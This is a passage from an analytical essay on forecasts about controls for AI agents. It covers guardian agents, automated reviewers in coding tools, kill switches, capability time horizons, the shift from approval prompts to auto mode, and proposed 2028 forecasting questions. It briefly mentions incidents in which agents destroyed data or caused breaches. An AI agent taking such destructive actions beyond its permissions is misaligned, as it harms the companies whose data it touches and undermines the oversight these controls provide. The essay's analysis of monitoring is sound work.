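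| Applications with task-specific agents (Gartner) | 5% to 40%, August 2025 to end of 2026 | 1.9 |

Where Gartner gave the starting share as "less than" a number, the table uses that number, so the true rate would have to be higher.

Zero trust is more like role-based access control than multi-factor authentication, because each company has to work out for itself who needs access to what. The zero-trust forecast required faster adoption than role-based access control ever had, which is a reason to doubt that it came true on a strict definition. The applications forecast required a faster rise than multi-factor authentication had with Microsoft's help. That is possible, because a software company can add an agent to its product without waiting for customers to do anything, but it would be exceptionally fast.

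### Guardian agents, breaches and fines

Gartner divides guardian agents into reviewers, which check what an AI produces; monitors, which track what agents do; and protectors, which can block actions or change permissions while an agent is working. By these definitions, the automated reviewers in Claude Code and Codex are protectors.

Built-in automated reviewers would hardly appear in a market forecast. Anthropic doesn't charge extra for its reviewer, so the reviewer brings in no revenue of its own. Every coding agent could have an automated reviewer by 2030 while guardian agents made up only 3% of spending. The forecast is about whether companies will buy supervision as a separate product, and it could turn out wrong if supervision became so common that vendors included it at no extra charge.

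The 2030 forecast can be checked early, in 2028. According to IT Brew, Gartner estimates that businesses spend less than 1% of their agentic AI budgets on guardian agents and expects the share to rise to between 5% and 7% by 2028. If it is still below 2% then, 10% by 2030 will look unlikely. Checking would require spending figures that list guardian agents separately. Gartner's August forecast for the whole market in securing AI, which it expects to reach $4.8 billion in 2027, doesn't list them separately.

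Forrester's prediction for 2026 looks simpler to check, since one breach and some dismissals would confirm it. The July break-in at Hugging Face is a strong candidate for the breach, but the OpenAI agents involved were in a test environment, while Forrester wrote of a "deployment" and had in mind companies building agents into their own work. The dismissals are harder to confirm because employers seldom explain why someone left. Forrester's newer predictions don't help much on permissions. *In 2027, AI could account for 20% of all business tech spend* (Gibson, 2026) lists their highlights, including a global outage caused by faulty AI-generated code. Such an outage could happen even if a person had approved every action the coding agent took.

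In October 2026 Gartner also predicted that by 2028 a quarter of enterprise security breaches would trace back to misuse of AI agents, according to Lee and to 钛媒体's *Gartner 2027十大技术趋势* ("Gartner's ten technology trends for 2027"). Investigators could disagree about which breaches "trace back" to an agent. If an attacker steals an employee's password, signs in, and tells the employee's AI assistant to collect customer files, one investigator might record the cause as a stolen password and another as a misused agent.

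IDC's kill switch forecast is the only one here about what happens to companies that lack a particular control. It would be useful if correct, because it estimates what not having a kill switch costs. But IDC doesn't say whether the 25% is relative to what companies with kill switches pay or to what the same companies pay now. Companies without kill switches may well have weaker security overall, which would lead insurers to charge them more anyway. Isolating the effect of the kill switch would require comparing insurers' quotes for companies that are alike except for whether they have one.

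### Forecasts of capability

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do are much more careful. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly collects predictions from AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in the industry, members of the public and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the predictions submitted between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

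Two of the questions used METR's time horizon, which measures the length of software task, in hours of work for a human expert, that an AI model can complete with a given success rate. The panel's median answers were:

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year by which 8 hours at 80% success is as likely as not | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

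The best model had a horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That result reached the public's forecast for December and nearly reached the experts'. If the horizon doubled every six months from there, it would pass eight hours in January 2027, so the experts' date of 2030 looks about three years too late.

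The panel also gave a median probability of 80% that most of its members will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. To qualify, a system on sale would have to outperform nine in ten professionals at nearly all the useful non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. If this happens, the median expert expects it in 2050.

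These forecasts can be scored, unlike most of those from the research firms, but they aren't enough to predict what companies will allow agents to do. An agent with an 80% success rate fails at one task in five, which a programmer might accept for a draft that tests will check, but no bank would accept for payments. METR's figure also doesn't distinguish harmless failures, such as giving up on a task, from damaging ones, such as deleting a database.

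Greater capability can also lead to tighter restrictions, as it did with Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra. Someone who correctly forecast both models' abilities in January 2026 might still have wrongly expected broad access as soon as they were ready.

Capability forecasts are most useful for estimating when questions about permissions will come up. If agents can reliably do a day's work by early 2027, approval prompts every few minutes will be a much larger nuisance than they were in 2025, putting more pressure on vendors to remove them. Vendors will still have to decide whether to replace the prompts with a sandbox, an automated reviewer or nothing.

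### OpenAI's remark about late 2026

In an April post on Auto-review, Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI made one of the few public predictions about agents' permissions. They wrote that the field should aim for agents that "can be trusted to have the same level of permissions as employees". The passage is headed "Oversight in the Far Future", and they add in a footnote that by far future "we may mean as soon as late-2026".

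This is an aside, probably half a joke, and "may" makes it hard to hold anyone to. But it came from the people who build the controls, so it is worth comparing with what happened. By early December, OpenAI had moved some way in that direction with dots, its always-on agents. But as of September Codex still sent approval requests to the user by default, and dots had to ask before sensitive actions. OpenAI's published rules bar even its own staff from choosing Codex's full access mode.

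OpenAI's agents therefore don't appear to have reached employee-level permissions, at least in the products it sells. The phrase is unclear, though, partly because employees have limits too. Amazon's staff need a second person's review for access to live systems, so an agent with the same permissions would also need that review. An agent also works much faster than an employee and may be running in hundreds of copies, so the same permissions could allow far more damage in the same time.

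### Extending a trend past a change of default

Another way to forecast is to extend a current trend. In June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule letting it run some shell commands without asking for permission, and the share was rising by about one percentage point a week. If that pace continued, the share would reach 90% in about 40 weeks.

On a straight line, the remaining 40.5 points take about 40 weeks, which gives late March 2027. A logistic curve takes longer. With a ceiling of 100%, its weekly growth equals r × a × (1 − a), where a is the current share. Putting in the June figures gives the speed:

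0.01 = r × 0.495 × 0.505, so r ≈ 0.040 per week

The time to reach 90% is then:

t = [ln(0.90 / 0.10) − ln(0.495 / 0.505)] / 0.040 ≈ 55 weeks

That gives early July 2027. The two methods give dates more than three months apart, but they would have been almost impossible to distinguish in the autumn. By 28 September, 15 weeks after mid-June, the straight line had reached 64.5% and the logistic curve 64.1%.

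By then Anthropic had made auto mode the default on every plan, so users who kept it no longer needed a rule to avoid most prompts. If 64% of users had rules by that date and 80% of the rest kept the new default, about 93% of users would be letting some shell commands run without asking. The 80% is roughly the share of Microsoft's new customers that kept multi-factor authentication. The share of users letting some commands run would have passed 90% roughly six months before the straight line did and nine months before the logistic curve.

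The share of users who had written a rule could easily have grown more slowly than the extrapolation. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules and asks far fewer questions, so a new user has little reason to write any. That share might level off at 65% and never reach 90%. The extrapolation would then be too slow for one version of the question and too fast for the other, because it assumed that users would keep making the decision. A better forecast in June would have estimated when Anthropic was likely to change the default, since the company had already been expanding auto mode to more plans for three months.

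### Four questions for the end of 2028

Forecasts about agent controls would be more useful if they specified a decision that outsiders can observe. Each question below has a date and a source that could settle it. The starting estimates are rough judgements based on the cases so far.

| Question | What would settle it | Starting estimate |
|---|---|---|
| On 1 December 2028, does a new installation of Codex, or its successor, send requests to leave the sandbox to an automated reviewer by default? | OpenAI's documentation, confirmed with a fresh installation on an individual paid plan | 75% |
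| On that date, do Anthropic and OpenAI both still require vetting before their newest flagship model will write a working exploit for a published flaw? | The access rules each company publishes | 75% |
| By that date, does Microsoft disable inactive agents by default for new business customers? | Microsoft's Entra documentation | 60% |
| In 2028, do at least 20% of large organisations with autonomous agents report having cut an agent's autonomy or access after an incident in the previous year? | A survey of at least 400 randomly chosen organisations, by a university or statistics office | 50% |

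For Codex, the estimate starts high because Anthropic went from a preview to a default in less than five months, and GitHub already offers something similar. The estimate should rise if OpenAI stops counting reviews towards customers' usage, since cost is one of the likely reasons it has held back. It should fall if there is a widely reported case in which Auto-review approved a command that destroyed a company's data. It should also fall if OpenAI shows signs of planning to drop the sandbox, because the agent would then have no boundary that it needs permission to cross.

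The exploit question depends mostly on open-weight models. If one matched and kept pace with the best gated models at hacking, vetting would achieve little, and the probability should fall sharply. Another jump in capability, or a government rule requiring vetting, should raise it. The question specifies the newest flagship because both companies may relax the rules for older models first, which could be mistaken for the end of gating.

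Microsoft already has such a policy, but in 2026 it was a preview that administrators had to turn on. A general release or a breach that began with a forgotten agent would raise the probability. Two years is enough time, since Microsoft switched on multi-factor authentication for new customers a year after making it free. The main obstacle could be complaints about disrupted work. For example, an agent that helps with a company's annual accounts might be idle for ten months and then be disabled when the company needs it.

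The survey question is a version of Gartner's demotion forecast that someone could score. It covers only organisations with at least ten agents that can act without approval, and it counts an organisation if it reduced at least one agent's autonomy for more than 30 days. An hour-long restriction by a security system therefore wouldn't count. With 400 responses, a result near 20% would have a margin of error of about four points, so 19% would be too close to treat as a clear failure. If nobody runs such a survey, the question should be cancelled rather than counted as a "no".

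More incidents like the one at PocketOS would raise the probability, but only if companies respond by restricting the agent. Railway and Replit instead mostly limited the damage an agent's mistake could do. If other vendors do the same, companies will have less reason to demote agents that make mistakes, and the survey could find few demotions even in a year with many incidents.
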